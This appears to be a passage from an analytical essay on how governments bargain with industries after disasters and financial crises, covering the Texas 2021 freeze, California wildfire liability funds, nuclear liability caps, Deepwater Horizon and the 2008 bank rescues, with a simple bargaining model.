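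In February 2011 a cold spell knocked out power plants, and ERCOT cut off electricity to about 3.2 million customers in rotating blackouts. Federal investigators advised plant owners and gas producers to winterize their equipment, for example by insulating pipes and heating exposed instruments. They noted that Texas had received similar advice after a freeze in 1989. The legislature responded by requiring companies to file emergency plans, but it did not require them to winterize their plants.

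Texas relied on prices to get owners to insulate their power plants. It pays most generators only for the power they sell, and in a shortage the price could rise to $9,000 per megawatt-hour. In theory, the chance to sell power at that price should have justified the cost of insulating a plant so that it kept running.

During the storm of February 2021, frozen equipment and a shortage of gas shut down so many plants that ERCOT cut off power to more than 4.5 million homes and businesses, many of them for days. Texas attributed 246 deaths to the storm. High prices had been too weak an incentive for owners to prepare their plants for the cold, perhaps because such storms are rare and owners expected their plants to survive. Incentives for plant owners could not have solved the whole problem, because gas wells and pipelines also froze, and some lost the electricity they needed to supply the power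 plants.

### Thirty years to pay for one week

The Texas utility commission ordered the price held at the maximum of $9,000 per megawatt-hour to keep every available plant running, and it stayed there for about four days. A retailer that had promised customers power at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour ($120 per megawatt-hour) lost $8,880 on each megawatt-hour it had to buy at that price, 26 times the loss per megawatt-hour in California's worst month. The state's independent market monitor concluded that ERCOT had kept the price at the maximum for about 32 hours too long. The Texas Senate voted to correct the prices afterwards, but the House did not act, so sellers kept the money. Energy Transfer, a pipeline company, reported a gain of about $2.4 billion.

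The legislature instead spread the cost over time by authorizing bonds of up to thirty years, which customers repay through charges on their bills. ERCOT's bonds raised $2.1 billion for companies that had bought power at extreme prices and $800 million, lent by the state's rainy-day fund, to cover the debts of companies that had not paid. Gas utilities recovered about $3.5 billion through a separate bond sale. The state did not guarantee all this debt, but its laws made the charges almost impossible to avoid so that investors would lend at low interest rates.

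The bonds spared many households an enormous bill in a single month, but customers would still pay what the sellers had charged, with interest. The gas producers and generators did not have to give anything up in exchange.

The same legislature imposed the winterization duty separately in Senate Bill 3, which the governor signed in June 2021. Power plants and transmission companies must meet the utility commission's standards for preparing for extreme weather. The commission must inspect them and can fine violators up to $1 million a day. Gas facilities must also winterize, but only if regulators have identified them as critical to the electricity supply, and the law gave officials until September 2022 to finish the map identifying them. The law also required an emergency program to lower electricity prices when they had been at the maximum for 12 hours within a day.

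Brazos Electric, a large cooperative that supplied power to 16 smaller cooperatives, filed for bankruptcy on March 1, 2021, without waiting for the legislature to act. It did so rather than pass on a bill of about $2 billion from ERCOT to the smaller cooperatives' members. Under ERCOT's rules, other companies in the market would have had to cover whatever Brazos did not pay. Brazos kept delivering electricity while it disputed the bill in court. It eventually agreed to pay ERCOT about $1.4 billion and sell its power plants, and it stopped generating electricity.

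## What happens when the industry caused the disaster itself?

The Texas power companies mostly owed money to their suppliers and to one another. A company whose equipment burns down a town owes money to the people who lived there, and if the state limits that debt, people who lost their homes may also lose some of their compensation. California's electricity companies faced claims from victims after their lines started wildfires. A Pennsylvania utility faced similar claims after the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, and BP did after its oil well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico.

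### Liable even when careful

In November 2018 a worn hook broke on a PG&E transmission line that was about a century old. The cable it had held swung loose and threw sparks onto dry ground. The resulting Camp Fire destroyed most of the town of Paradise and killed 85 people, and PG&E later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. The company was already on criminal probation over a gas pipeline explosion that killed eight people in San Bruno in 2010.

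California makes utilities pay for property damage from fires that their equipment starts, even if they did nothing wrong. The state constitution entitles owners to compensation when a public project damages their property, and courts have applied this to private utilities. The reasoning is that everyone who benefits from a power line should share the cost of the harm it does. The cost is shared only if the utility can pass it on to its customers, which the state commission allows only when the utility has acted prudently. In 2017 the commission refused to let San Diego Gas & Electric charge customers for $379 million in remaining costs from fires in 2007, according to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 1054 analysis* (2019).

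The utilities wanted to pay only when they had been negligent. A commission that lawmakers set up in 2018 also recommended this change. The argument is much stronger for a careful utility that had bad luck with the wind than for PG&E, whose hook had been wearing away for decades.

PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, 18 years after its first filing, and estimated the fire claims at $30 billion. It settled with insurers, who had already paid many homeowners, for $11 billion in cash. It promised individual victims $13.5 billion, half of it in PG&E shares, which made them part-owners of the company that had caused the fires. The victims' trust eventually paid about 70 percent of each claim's value. PG&E's old shareholders kept a reduced stake.

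### A fund, a certificate and a cap

The other two big utilities were still solvent in 2019, but credit-rating agencies warned that they would probably downgrade them unless the state took meaningful action by July 12. Governor Gavin Newsom proposed a wildfire fund in late June and signed it into law, as AB 1054, on the day of the deadline. Lawmakers kept the rule that utilities must pay even when they are not at fault, but gave the companies the fund to help cover their liabilities.

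The fund can pay about $21 billion in claims, but it covers only fires that started after the law took effect, so it did nothing for the people of Paradise. Shareholders of the three utilities owe half, with $7.5 billion due at the start and $300 million a year for ten years. PG&E's share of this is 64 percent. Customers pay the other half through a charge of about half a cent per kilowatt-hour, which was due to end around 2021, when they would have finished paying for the electricity the state bought during the 2001 crisis. KQED's *Newsom Signs Wildfire Liability Bill* (2019) notes that several Bay Area mayors also objected to the law because it would make it harder for local governments to buy the utilities' lines.

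The fund pays claims above $1 billion a year, or above the utility's required insurance if that is higher. Shareholders must repay the fund only if the state commission then finds that the utility behaved unreasonably. Their repayments over three years are capped at 20 percent of their investment in the company's power lines. When lawmakers were debating the bill, the cap was about $2.1 billion for PG&E and $2.2 billion for Southern California Edison.

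If Edison carelessly starts a fire that causes $10 billion of damage, its insurance pays the first $1 billion and the fund pays the other $9 billion. Edison's shareholders then repay $2.2 billion. The fund, which customers and the shareholders of other utilities helped to fill, bears the remaining $6.8 billion. Without the law, Edison's shareholders would have owed the $9 billion. The law caps the company's liability but, unlike the cap Congress gave the airlines in 2001, leaves victims' claims intact. It also creates moral hazard, because once a careless fire has caused more than $3.2 billion of damage, further damage costs the shareholders nothing.

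Lawmakers tried to offset this with conditions. A utility that wants the cap needs a safety certificate, which requires an approved plan for preventing fires, a safety committee on the board and executive pay that rewards safety. Normally a utility must prove that it behaved reasonably, but with a certificate, the commission presumes that it did unless somebody raises "serious doubt". The burden of proof then returns to the utility. Consumer advocates disliked this because customers' representatives know much less than the company about how it maintained its lines.

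The three utilities also had to spend $5 billion on fire safety without earning a profit on it. Utilities normally charge customers a return for shareholders on everything they build. The governor's advisers estimated that giving up this return would save customers about $2.5 billion over twenty years. The requirement started at $3 billion and rose during negotiations, according to Greentech Media's *California Assembly Passes $21B Wildfire Fund for Utilities*.

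To join the fund, PG&E also had to leave bankruptcy by June 30, 2020, under a plan that the state commission approved. Newsom rejected its first plan. He accepted a later version after PG&E agreed to replace most of its board, pay no dividends for about three years and accept a process of escalating penalties that could end with the loss of its license. The commission used the first step of that process in 2021, after finding that PG&E had not prioritized its riskiest lines when clearing trees.

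### Did the conditions reduce fires?

Serious fires broke out soon after the new rules took effect. In September 2020, a tree fell on a PG&E line and started the Zogg Fire, which killed four people. In July 2021, another tree fell on a PG&E line and started the Dixie Fire, which burned nearly a million acres.

PG&E then changed the settings on its lines so that they cut the power within a fraction of a second when something touches them. It reported 68 percent fewer ignitions on those lines in 2022 than in an average year between 2018 and 2020. PG&E had an incentive to report a large drop, but independent work supports the figure. The economists Cody Warner, Duncan Callaway and Meredith Fowlie found in a 2024 paper that the fast settings prevented fires far more cheaply than burying lines or cutting back trees, even counting the cost of the extra power cuts. The 2019 law did not require these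 settings. It may have encouraged PG&E to look for a measure like this, or the Dixie Fire alone may have prompted the change.

San Diego Gas & Electric's record complicates the case for the law. After the 2007 fires, the company spent about $1 billion of its customers' money on stronger equipment and better weather monitoring, and its lines caused no catastrophic fire in the years that followed. It did this long before there was a fund, a certificate or a cap, while it faced strict liability and a regulator that might not let it pass the cost on to customers. However, its territory is the smallest of the three utilities', and its record doesn't show that PG&E could have done the same as quickly.

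The Eaton Fire killed 19 people near Los Angeles in January 2025 and destroyed more than 9,400 homes and businesses. County investigators concluded in August 2026 that sparks from an idle Edison transmission tower caused the fire, according to *Utility's idle transmission tower caused 2025 Eaton fire that killed 19* (Taxin and Weber, 2026). The line had carried no power since 1971. Edison held a valid safety certificate when the fire started, received only weeks earlier. The company says that poor emergency response and overgrown vegetation made the fire worse, and it has claims against other agencies.

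So the conditions probably helped make everyday ignitions rarer, but they did not prevent another disaster. It is hard to say more, because catastrophic fires are few and depend heavily on wind and drought. The state has struggled with the same problem. It did not require the utilities' fire-prevention plans to estimate the cost per avoided ignition until 2025, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California enacts new electric transmission financing programs* (2025).

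### Asking again, with and without a crisis

The Eaton Fire threatened to empty the fund, and rating agencies downgraded the utilities again. In September 2025 lawmakers passed SB 254, which adds an $18 billion account for later fires, funded half by customers and half by shareholders. The California State Assembly's *SB 254* (2025) shows that part of the shareholders' half is conditional. Customers will pay the old electricity-crisis charge for another ten years, until 2045. Shareholders owe $300 million a year from 2029, for a total of about $5 billion, but they will owe the other $3.9 billion only if the fund's administrator decides it is needed. The law also requires the utilities to spend a further $6 billion on safety without earning a profit on it. Newsom's own administration called the account a stop-gap.

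The California Earthquake Authority, which administers the fund, then studied what might replace it. Its *Enhancing California's Resiliency to Natural Catastrophes* (2026) lists options that include ending strict liability, a state backstop, and a legal minimum for the share of executive pay tied to safety. The proposed minimum suggests that the 2019 pay condition was too loose. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog complained to legislators that the study put no blame on the utilities, whose misconduct had caused many of the fires. A fund with a 75 percent chance of lasting twenty years would need about $36 billion, according to Risk & Insurance's *California Faces $36 Billion Price Tag to Build Durable Wildfire Catastrophe Fund* (2026).

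In August 2026 Newsom asked lawmakers to reduce what utilities pay after fires, partly by stopping insurers from suing them to recover what the insurers had paid homeowners. The insurers ran advertisements against a "utility bailout", and fire survivors protested outside the governor's mansion. *Newsom makes last-minute push for California utilities to pay less for wildfires* (Kuang and Sumagaysay, 2026) reported that the utilities were in no imminent financial danger and that their profits had risen the year before. Newsom had to settle for a bill that would pay victims faster and bar bonuses for utility executives after very destructive fires, which disappointed PG&E. *California Legislature to vote on wildfire reforms* (Austin, 2026) called the outcome a rare loss for Newsom.

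The utilities obtained a cap in about two weeks in 2019, when a downgrade was days away. They failed in 2026, when they had the governor's support but no deadline. Victims and insurers were also better organized by then, so the lack of a deadline may not fully explain the failure.

### A cap before the first accident

Nuclear companies asked for a liability cap before they had built many reactors. In the 1950s the federal government wanted private companies to build them. Insurers would cover no more than $60 million per reactor, while a 1957 government study estimated that the worst accident it considered might cause $7 billion of property damage. Reactor makers and utilities told Congress they would not go ahead without protection. Congress had reason to believe them, because utilities could keep building coal plants instead.

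The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required the operators of large reactors to buy all the private insurance available. The government promised another $500 million, and the act capped everyone's combined liability at the sum of the two, $560 million. In the study's worst case, victims would have received 8 cents for each dollar of property they lost.

Congress gradually moved the risk back to the industry, without waiting for an accident. In 1966 it made operators give up most of their legal defenses for serious accidents, so that victims would not have to prove negligence. In 1975 it began replacing the government's promise of $500 million with a shared pool, into which every operator would pay up to $5 million for each reactor it owned after an accident at any plant. By 1982 there were 80 licensed reactors, so the pool was worth $400 million. Together with $160 million of private insurance,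 that equaled the old cap, and the government's promise ended.

The same two layers exist today, with larger numbers. Each site has $500 million of private insurance. Beyond that, the operators owe up to about $166 million for each reactor, in installments of no more than about $25 million a year. With some 95 reactors, the total is

0.5 + 95 × 0.166 ≈ $16.3 billion.

If damage goes beyond that, the operators owe nothing more under the act. Congress has promised to do whatever is necessary to compensate the victims, which may mean spending public money or charging the industry again. Tran (2026) notes in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that states often become the reinsurer of last resort when the damage from a nuclear accident exceeds private cover.

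Nobody knows what the cap is worth to the industry. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell calculated in 1990 that its later version subsidized each reactor by about $22 million a year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their method in 1998 and got $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $600,000 in 2008 and warned that the figure was highly uncertain. The estimates differ so much because they depend on the chance of an accident that has never happened in the United States.

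### Who cleaned up Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open in one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the reactor's core melted. The building held in most of the radiation, and most studies have found no detectable effect on the health of people nearby.

The liability cap therefore never mattered. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, and private insurers paid them. But the owner, General Public Utilities, had insured its property for only $300 million, and it now had a wrecked, radioactive reactor beside a river. The clean-up took until 1993 and cost about $1 billion. Federal regulators also kept the undamaged reactor next door shut for more than six years, which deprived the company of that reactor's income when it most needed the money.

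In 1981 Pennsylvania's governor, Dick Thornburgh, proposed that the company and its customers pay about a third of the cost of cleaning up Three Mile Island. The federal government and the rest of the electricity industry would each pay about a quarter, and insurers and the states of Pennsylvania and New Jersey would cover the remainder. The final contributions roughly followed this plan. Federal money came largely as research funding, on the grounds that engineers could learn from the melted core. Other utilities had little legal duty to contribute, but all those that owned reactors had an interest in not leaving the damaged one as a lasting reminder of the accident.

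### Hostages of each other

The same interest led the industry to inspect itself. Within nine months of the accident, nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. Its teams, which include engineers from other companies' plants, spend about two weeks at each plant, watch how people work and grade the plant against the industry's best practice. INPO shares the grades with the other chief executives but not with the public. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees described an annual meeting at which executives learned who had done well and who had done badly.

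Utilities faced financial pressure as well as embarrassment. The industry's mutual insurer, which they also founded after the accident, required INPO membership for cover and considered the grades when setting premiums. The shared pool under Price-Anderson added to this pressure. At today's rates, a company with six reactors could owe almost $1 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

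This fits Trout's account of when insurance makes an industry safer. He expects the largest gains for catastrophic accidents that hurt bystanders, because customers don't punish a company for those as they do for a bad product. He also prefers a specialized insurer that a few large companies own together, because it knows the business and its owners suffer from each other's mistakes.

At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure worked only after the federal regulator used its power to close the plant. INPO had criticized the plant's management for years without much effect. In March 1987 federal regulators learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to close. Only then did INPO's president tell the company's board that its top managers were the problem, and they soon left.

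The government also regulated safety itself rather than leaving it to INPO. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission paused new licenses and ordered changes to control rooms, operator training and emergency plans. It later required each site to carry more than $1 billion of insurance to cover cleanup after an accident.

Reactors became more reliable. The average American reactor shut itself down automatically in an emergency about seven times a year in 1980 and less than once a year by 2000. INPO and the stricter federal rules arrived together, so their separate contributions can't be measured. Utilities also had a commercial reason to comply, since a plant that rarely shuts down sells more electricity. An industry whose safety measures only cost money would probably find self-inspection harder to keep up.

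### BP's twenty billion dollars

In September 2009, BP told the federal regulator that it didn't support a proposal to make safety-management programs compulsory on offshore rigs. It disliked such extensive and prescriptive rules and said voluntary programs were working well. On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig, which was drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded and killed 11 workers. Oil poured from the seabed for 87 days.

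When the Deepwater Horizon spill began in 2010, federal law already capped BP's liability. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, a company had to pay the whole cost of cleaning up an offshore spill but no more than $75 million for other losses, such as lost fishing income or hotel bookings. BP said within weeks that it would pay all legitimate claims regardless of the cap, and it formally waived the cap in court that October.

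BP's decision to waive the cap was more likely self-interested than generous. The cap did not apply if the company had been grossly negligent or had broken a federal safety rule, and it did not block claims under state law. Insisting on it would have caused enormous public anger, and BP would probably have lost the protection anyway. A federal judge found BP grossly negligent in 2014.

On June 16, 2010, President Obama met BP's leaders at the White House. BP agreed to pay $20 billion over three and a half years into a fund for claims, to back the fund with its American assets and to pay no dividends for three quarters. Kenneth Feinberg, who had run the compensation fund for the victims of September 11, administered the fund. Obama had no legal power to order any of this. Joe Barton, a Republican congressman from Texas, called the deal a "shakedown" and apologized to BP, then withdrew the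 apology under pressure from his own party.

BP could afford to agree because it had earned about $14 billion in 2009. But its chief executive, Tony Hayward, later said that lenders had stopped lending to it in June 2010 and that it had come close to financial disaster. With a sum agreed and spread over years, investors knew roughly what they were facing. BP never asked any government for money, and by 2018 it estimated the total cost of the spill at about $65 billion. Its case suggests that a company that causes a disaster on this scale can pay for it if it is rich enough beforehand.

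### A government without a submarine

The government did need BP to work on the leaking well, which was almost a mile underwater. The Coast Guard had neither the robots nor the engineers to work at that depth. When reporters asked why the government didn't push BP aside, Thad Allen, the admiral in charge of the response, replied, "Replace them with what?" Officials could order BP to try harder, but at first they couldn't judge its plans. Energy Secretary Steven Chu brought in scientists from the national laboratories, and by the summer BP needed their approval for each important step.

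There is little sign that BP used this dependence in the bargaining, and the White House got its $20 billion while the oil was still flowing. The government could fine BP up to $4,300 for each barrel that reached the sea. On the 3.19 million barrels for which a court eventually held it responsible, that came to a possible $13.7 billion. A threat to stop work on the well would have hurt BP more than anyone, so nobody had to take it seriously.

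The dependence also did less visible harm by leaving officials with poor information. Early official estimates of the leak rose from 1,000 to 5,000 barrels a day, while the real figure was around 60,000. BP's internal estimates were much higher than the official ones, and in 2012 it pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress by concealing them, as well as to crimes over the 11 deaths. With a better estimate, engineers might have realized sooner that some of the early attempts to plug the well couldn't work against such a strong flow.

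The industry and its regulator later dealt with part of this problem. Four of BP's rivals started a company that keeps deep-well capping equipment ready, and the Interior Department began requiring drillers to show they had access to such equipment before getting a permit. The department also made safety-management programs compulsory that autumn. Congress, however, never repealed the $75 million cap. A national commission recommended an offshore version of INPO, but when the oil companies created a safety center in 2011, they put it inside their own lobbying organization. The oil industry also lacks the shared pool of liability that makes one nuclear operator pay for another's accident.

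### What each side could threaten

| Case | What the industry wanted | What the state gave | What the industry gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| California utilities, 2019 | An end to liability without fault | A $21 billion fund and a cap on shareholders' repayments | $10.5 billion, safety spending without profit, certificates |
| Nuclear companies, 1957 | Protection from claims beyond their insurance | A cap and $500 million of public cover | Purchase of all available insurance; from 1975, a shared pool |
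| Three Mile Island's owner, 1979 to 1993 | Help with the clean-up | About a quarter of the cost in federal money | About a third of the cost; six years without its other reactor |
| BP, 2010 | A predictable bill and a future in the Gulf | An agreed process for claims; no money | A $20 billion fund, no use of its cap, suspended dividends |

The nuclear companies of 1957 had the strongest bargaining position, because they could walk away from something the government wanted built. They gave very little in return for public liability cover, and Congress took 25 years to move that cover onto the industry. General Public Utilities had one of the weakest positions. It could not walk away from its reactor, and regulators controlled whether its other one could run. It received money because a radioactive site had to be cleaned up, whoever owned it.

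California needed electricity and investors willing to finance it, but it also set the utilities' prices and could keep PG&E out of the fund. That power let it demand safety duties in the same law that gave the help, which Congress had failed to do for the airlines and the banks. The duties were easier to demand because a regulator already inspected the utilities and knew what to require.

BP was the richest of these companies and conceded the most. It did not need public money, but it was the largest oil producer in the Gulf, and its future there depended on federal permits and leases and on how hard prosecutors pursued it. The government could demand $20 billion because BP had the money. A poorer driller could have declared bankruptcy instead, and the fishermen would have had to rely on damages capped at $75 million, a federal spill fund with its own limit, or Congress.

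## What decides how much the state can demand?

A simple bargaining model partly explains why BP conceded so much more than the nuclear companies did in 1957. Evidence from the 2008 bank rescues supports part of the model and suggests what it leaves out.

### A rescue in numbers

Suppose a firm will be worth 100 to its owners if the state rescues it and 40 if it doesn't. The 40 is the firm's outside option, perhaps what the owners would keep after a bankruptcy. The rescue costs the state 30, and a collapse would cost it 50. In return, the firm pays a price P in cash, shares or expensive promises.

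With a deal, the owners gain 100 − P − 40 = 60 − P. The state spends 30, receives P and avoids a loss of 50, so it gains P + 20. The two gains always add up to 80, and the price only settles who gets how much. If the two sides split the gain equally, then

60 − P = P + 20, so P = 20.

The state is 10 out of pocket on the rescue but 40 better off than after a collapse.

If officials have prepared for the collapse and can limit its damage to 10, the state's gain shrinks to P − 20. The equal split then gives a price of 40, and the state makes a profit of 10 on the rescue. If instead a collapse would still cost 50 but the firm's outside option is 80, because a private investor is interested, the owners gain only 20 − P and the price falls to 0.

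In general, if V is the firm's value with a rescue, F its outside option, D the damage from a collapse and K the cost of the rescue,

P = ½ [(V − F) − (D − K)].

Each extra 10 of damage lowers the price by 5, so a firm whose failure would do more harm gets better terms. In this example, once the damage passes 90, the price turns negative and the state pays the firm in addition to rescuing it.

The equal split is an assumption. The mathematician John Nash derived it in 1950 from a few conditions that a reasonable bargain should meet, but both sides would prefer any price between −20 and 60 to no deal. A firm that will run out of cash within hours may have to pay close to 60.

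The state can also ask for something other than money. Suppose a safety duty would cost the firm 10 and spare the public 30 of future harm. Adding it to the deal raises the total gain from 80 to 100, so an equal split gives each side 50 instead of 40. The firm's cash payment falls from 20 to 0, but the state still gains overall because the duty prevents harm to the public. A state that asks only for shares and fees can therefore miss the better bargain, as Congress arguably did with the airlines and the banks.

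### Healthy banks in Washington and London

In October 2008 the American and British governments both wanted all their big banks to take public capital, including the healthy ones. When the chairman of Wells Fargo, Richard Kovacevich, objected, Treasury Secretary Paulson warned him that the terms would be worse if his regulator later found the bank short of capital. Wells Fargo signed that day with the other eight banks. In London, HSBC declined and put its own money into its British business, and Barclays raised capital privately at a cost of about 14 percent to stay out of the government's plan. The British government took large stakes in the banks that could not refuse, chiefly Royal Bank of Scotland and Lloyds.

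*Structural Power and Bank Bailouts in the United Kingdom and the United States* (2014), by the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke, compares these negotiations and attributes the difference to where the banks earned their money. HSBC made most of its revenue outside Britain, so British officials could do little to hurt it. The American banks depended on the American market for their future income. According to Culpepper's summary, *The economic footprint of its banks helped the US have a better bank bailout than the UK*, no healthy large American bank "had the credibility to defy American regulators". Structural power usually means a firm's influence over a state that depends on it, but here the banks also depended on the state. In the model's terms, Paulson's warning lowered Wells Fargo's outside option, which raised the price it would pay for aid.

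The argument explains well why Wells Fargo signed, but it is weaker evidence of how much Washington could have extracted. The Treasury paid close to a market price for Wells Fargo's shares, so the bank lost little by signing. The two countries' banks also differed in financial strength, not only in geography. Jensen (2016), in *Comment on The Power of Inaction by Cornelia Woll*, points out that Congress's slow passage of the rescue law had left the American banks weaker by mid-October. Several had just bought failing rivals or were urgently trying to raise capital, and Paulson later said that no banker in the room could have claimed to have too much capital.

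Scholars also disagree about which country's banks got the better deal. Culpepper stresses that American taxpayers shared in the recovery, and Jensen puts the American return on the two main bank programs at over $20 billion. Britain lost roughly £10 billion on Royal Bank of Scotland, selling its last shares in 2025. But Royal Bank of Scotland was in far worse shape than most of the nine American banks, and its rescue would probably have lost money on any terms. Schelkle (2015), in *Book review*, asks whether to measure the banks' power by the risk the public took on at the height of the crisis or by the final bill, and the answer can change which country's banks rank as more powerful.

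### Gaining by not getting organized

The political scientist Cornelia Woll offers a different explanation. For *The Power of Inaction* (Woll, 2014), she surveyed bank rescues in more than twenty countries, interviewed bankers, lawmakers and officials, and compared three pairs of similar countries: the United States with Britain, France with Germany, and Denmark with Ireland. Governments everywhere wanted the industry to organize a joint rescue and pay part of the cost. Where the banks failed to organize one, the state had to pay, so the industry gained by doing nothing. Her later article, *Politics in the Interest of Capital* (Woll, 2016), gives figures for four of the countries.

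| Country | What the state first committed (share of GDP) | How the banks took part | Net result for the state by 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 18% | Joint lending body; all major banks took capital together | Gain of €2.4 billion (0.1% of GDP) |
| Germany | 25% | Voluntary, after a joint plan broke down | Loss of €16.6 billion (0.7%) |
| Denmark | 256% | Industry fund paid first, with the state behind it | Gain of €0.7 billion (0.3%) |
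| Ireland | 328% | None as a group | Loss of €35.7 billion (22.3%) |

France's few banks were based in Paris and talked daily with one another and with their regulators. Germany's commercial, mutual and savings banks had separate associations and little solidarity. They helped rescue a few banks early on but stopped as the costs grew. Deutsche Bank's chief executive, Josef Ackermann, helped negotiate a national plan and then said he would be ashamed to take public money, which embarrassed any bank that needed it. Danish banks already had a joint fund for failing banks, which came out of the Nordic banking crisis of the 1990s, and they paid into it in exchange for public backing.

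Woll compares the negotiations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A bank that appears unable to cooperate is like a driver who has thrown away the steering wheel, so the government has to swerve.

Several reviewers doubt this. Reinke (2016), in *The Power of Banks and Governments*, argues that governments could impose punitive terms without waiting for the industry, and that resistance came from deliberate moves by individual banks. He had a stake in the dispute as Culpepper's co-author, but Ackermann's behavior fits his account. Schelkle thinks the banks may have been too weak and disorganized to carry the risk, and that incompetence decided the Irish outcome.

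Jensen objects that, with only six countries, a simpler explanation fits the evidence as well as Woll's does. Banks cooperated where the largest of them were in trouble and refused where the largest were sound. Deutsche Bank and HSBC could manage alone, while Denmark's dominant bank could not. Ireland fits this explanation less easily, because its biggest banks also needed help and still did not organize. Jensen replies that they mainly lacked cash, while the heavy losses were at smaller lenders they did not want to support. That is plausible, but it shows how easily an explanation can be adjusted to fit one more case. The six countries do support the modest claim that an industry is hard to hold to a joint payment when its strongest member can opt out.

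### How long a refusal lasts

Governments can also wait before offering money, which sometimes works for a few days. When the German lender Hypo Real Estate was failing in September 2008, Finance Minister Peer Steinbrück called in the heads of the private banks and then stayed away for two and a half days. An official later explained that the sooner a government representative joined the talks, the sooner the banks would ask for federal money. The banks and the European Central Bank provided the money for the rescue, and the state gave only guarantees. In New York that same month, Paulson told the banks, and had his staff tell reporters, that there would be no public money for Lehman Brothers. According to Jensen, the banks were then willing to share the risk on some of Lehman's worst assets. But no buyer would come forward without a government guarantee, and the day after Lehman filed for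 bankruptcy, the government rescued AIG.

The model shows why such refusals end. Once a firm is failing, the state compares the cost of a collapse, D, with the net cost of a rescue, K − P, and rescues the firm whenever

D > K − P.

This condition doesn't depend on anything the state announced earlier. In the first example, the state would rescue the firm even for free, because a collapse would do 50 in damage and a rescue would cost 30. If officials can limit the damage to 10, they will refuse any price below 20, and the firm knows it. Preparing for a collapse therefore raises the price the state can demand and makes a refusal credible.

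Private lenders face a similar temptation. A loan contract may threaten managers with bankruptcy to make them work harder, but once the firm is in trouble, everyone would rather abandon the contract. Chari and Kehoe (2009), in *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency and Optimal Regulation*, argue that governments find this temptation harder to resist than private parties do, because failing firms sell their assets in a hurry and push down prices for everyone else. They propose regulating before the crisis. In the 2013 version of the paper, limits on debt relative to a firm's value remove the government's reason to step in. The published version, *Bailouts, time inconsistency, and optimal regulation* (2016), adds a tax on size and finds that a legal power to rewrite a failing firm's contracts helps but isn't enough. The model assumes that private markets would work efficiently if nobody expected bailouts,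 which is an optimistic assumption about banks.

Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, study what happens when many firms take the same risk. Some forms of help, such as cutting interest rates, cost society about the same however many banks need them. Suppose that cost is 30 and each bank failure costs 10. The state will let two banks fail, because 20 is less than 30, but it will step in if ten are failing. A bank can therefore expect help if it makes the same gamble as nine others, but not if it gambles alone, which gives banks a reason to take the same risks. The state let Enron fail alone in 2001 but helped the airlines in 2020, when they were all in trouble at once. The airlines had not chosen a common risk, so their case fits only the part of the theory about when the state steps in.

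### What the law lets a rescuer take

A state might also demand more than its laws allow. AIG's shareholders argued that the New York Fed did this when it took most of the company in exchange for its 2008 loan. Starr International, a large shareholder controlled by AIG's former chief executive, Maurice Greenberg, sued in 2011 and claimed more than $40 billion in damages.

In *Starr International Company, Inc. v. USA* (2015), a trial judge at the Court of Federal Claims agreed with much of the complaint. He found that the law on emergency loans let the Federal Reserve charge interest but not take shares, and that the Fed had never demanded shares for such a loan in 75 years. He called the bargaining a "complete mismatch of negotiating leverage". AIG paid 12 percent interest when Citibank and Morgan Stanley were borrowing at about 3.5 percent or less. The judge also quoted an email in which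 one of the New York Fed's outside lawyers wrote during the takeover that the government was "on thin ice" and asked who would challenge it.

The shareholders still got nothing because, the judge reasoned, their shares would have been worth zero without the loan, so even its illegal terms had left them better off. Brookings' *Starr v. United States* called the ruling historic but expected it to have little effect. Two years later, the Federal Circuit's *Starr International Company v. United States* (2017) threw out the finding of illegality without deciding whether it was right, holding that any claim over the shares belonged to AIG, whose board had refused to sue. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2018, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*. The government had made at least $17.6 billion by selling the shares.

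So the courts have not settled whether the Federal Reserve could lawfully take the shares, and the case offers only weak protection to a firm that faces harsh terms. A court may rule years later, and a company that would otherwise have gone bankrupt will struggle to show a loss. The law probably matters more before the deal, because careful officials don't like to act when their legal authority is in doubt. Congress removed that doubt for TARP by requiring the Treasury to take warrants.

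### Money first or conditions first

Once a firm has been paid, its owners keep the money whether or not they accept another condition, so the state needs some other way to make them agree. Congress was in this position when it took over airport security after paying the airlines in 2001. The New York Fed started lending to AIG on September 16, 2008, but the trial judge found that nothing bound the company to hand over shares until the agreement of September 22. The Fed still got the shares because AIG depended on the rest of the loan and could hardly refuse to sign.

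Lending in stages keeps a firm dependent on the state, as it did with GM and Chrysler. A clause that lets the state change the terms later, like the one in the banks' contracts, helps only until the firm can repay.

Officials also bargain badly when they have to rely on the firm to tell them how much damage its collapse would do. In the first example, if they believe the damage would be 70 when it would really be 50, the price falls from 20 to 10, so the firm has a strong reason to encourage that mistake. Officials could test the warnings about Enron by asking others on Wall Street, but Ireland's government had worse information. Woll attributes its ruinous commitments to a series of misjudgments and to "outright deception on the part of the financial institutions".

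Time pressure makes it harder for the state to check how much help a company needs. AIG told the New York Fed on a Friday that it needed $13 billion to $18 billion, and by the end of the weekend the figure was over $75 billion.

### Friends in government

The model doesn't include friendship, but political connections do seem to affect who gets help. Faccio, Masulis and McConnell (2006), in *Political Connections and Corporate Bailouts*, compared 450 politically connected firms in 35 countries with similar firms without such ties from 1997 to 2002. A firm typically counted as connected if a top officer or large shareholder was a minister or member of parliament, or close to one. The connected firms were significantly more likely to be bailed out. Their advantage was larger when the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank was giving the country's government financial aid, which suggests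 that some of the aid reached well-connected companies.

Among the rescued firms, the connected ones performed worse than the others at the time and afterwards, so governments probably didn't choose them because they were better investments. The comparison doesn't rule out that their failure would have done more damage, because matching firms by observable features can miss how much a region or government depends on one of them.

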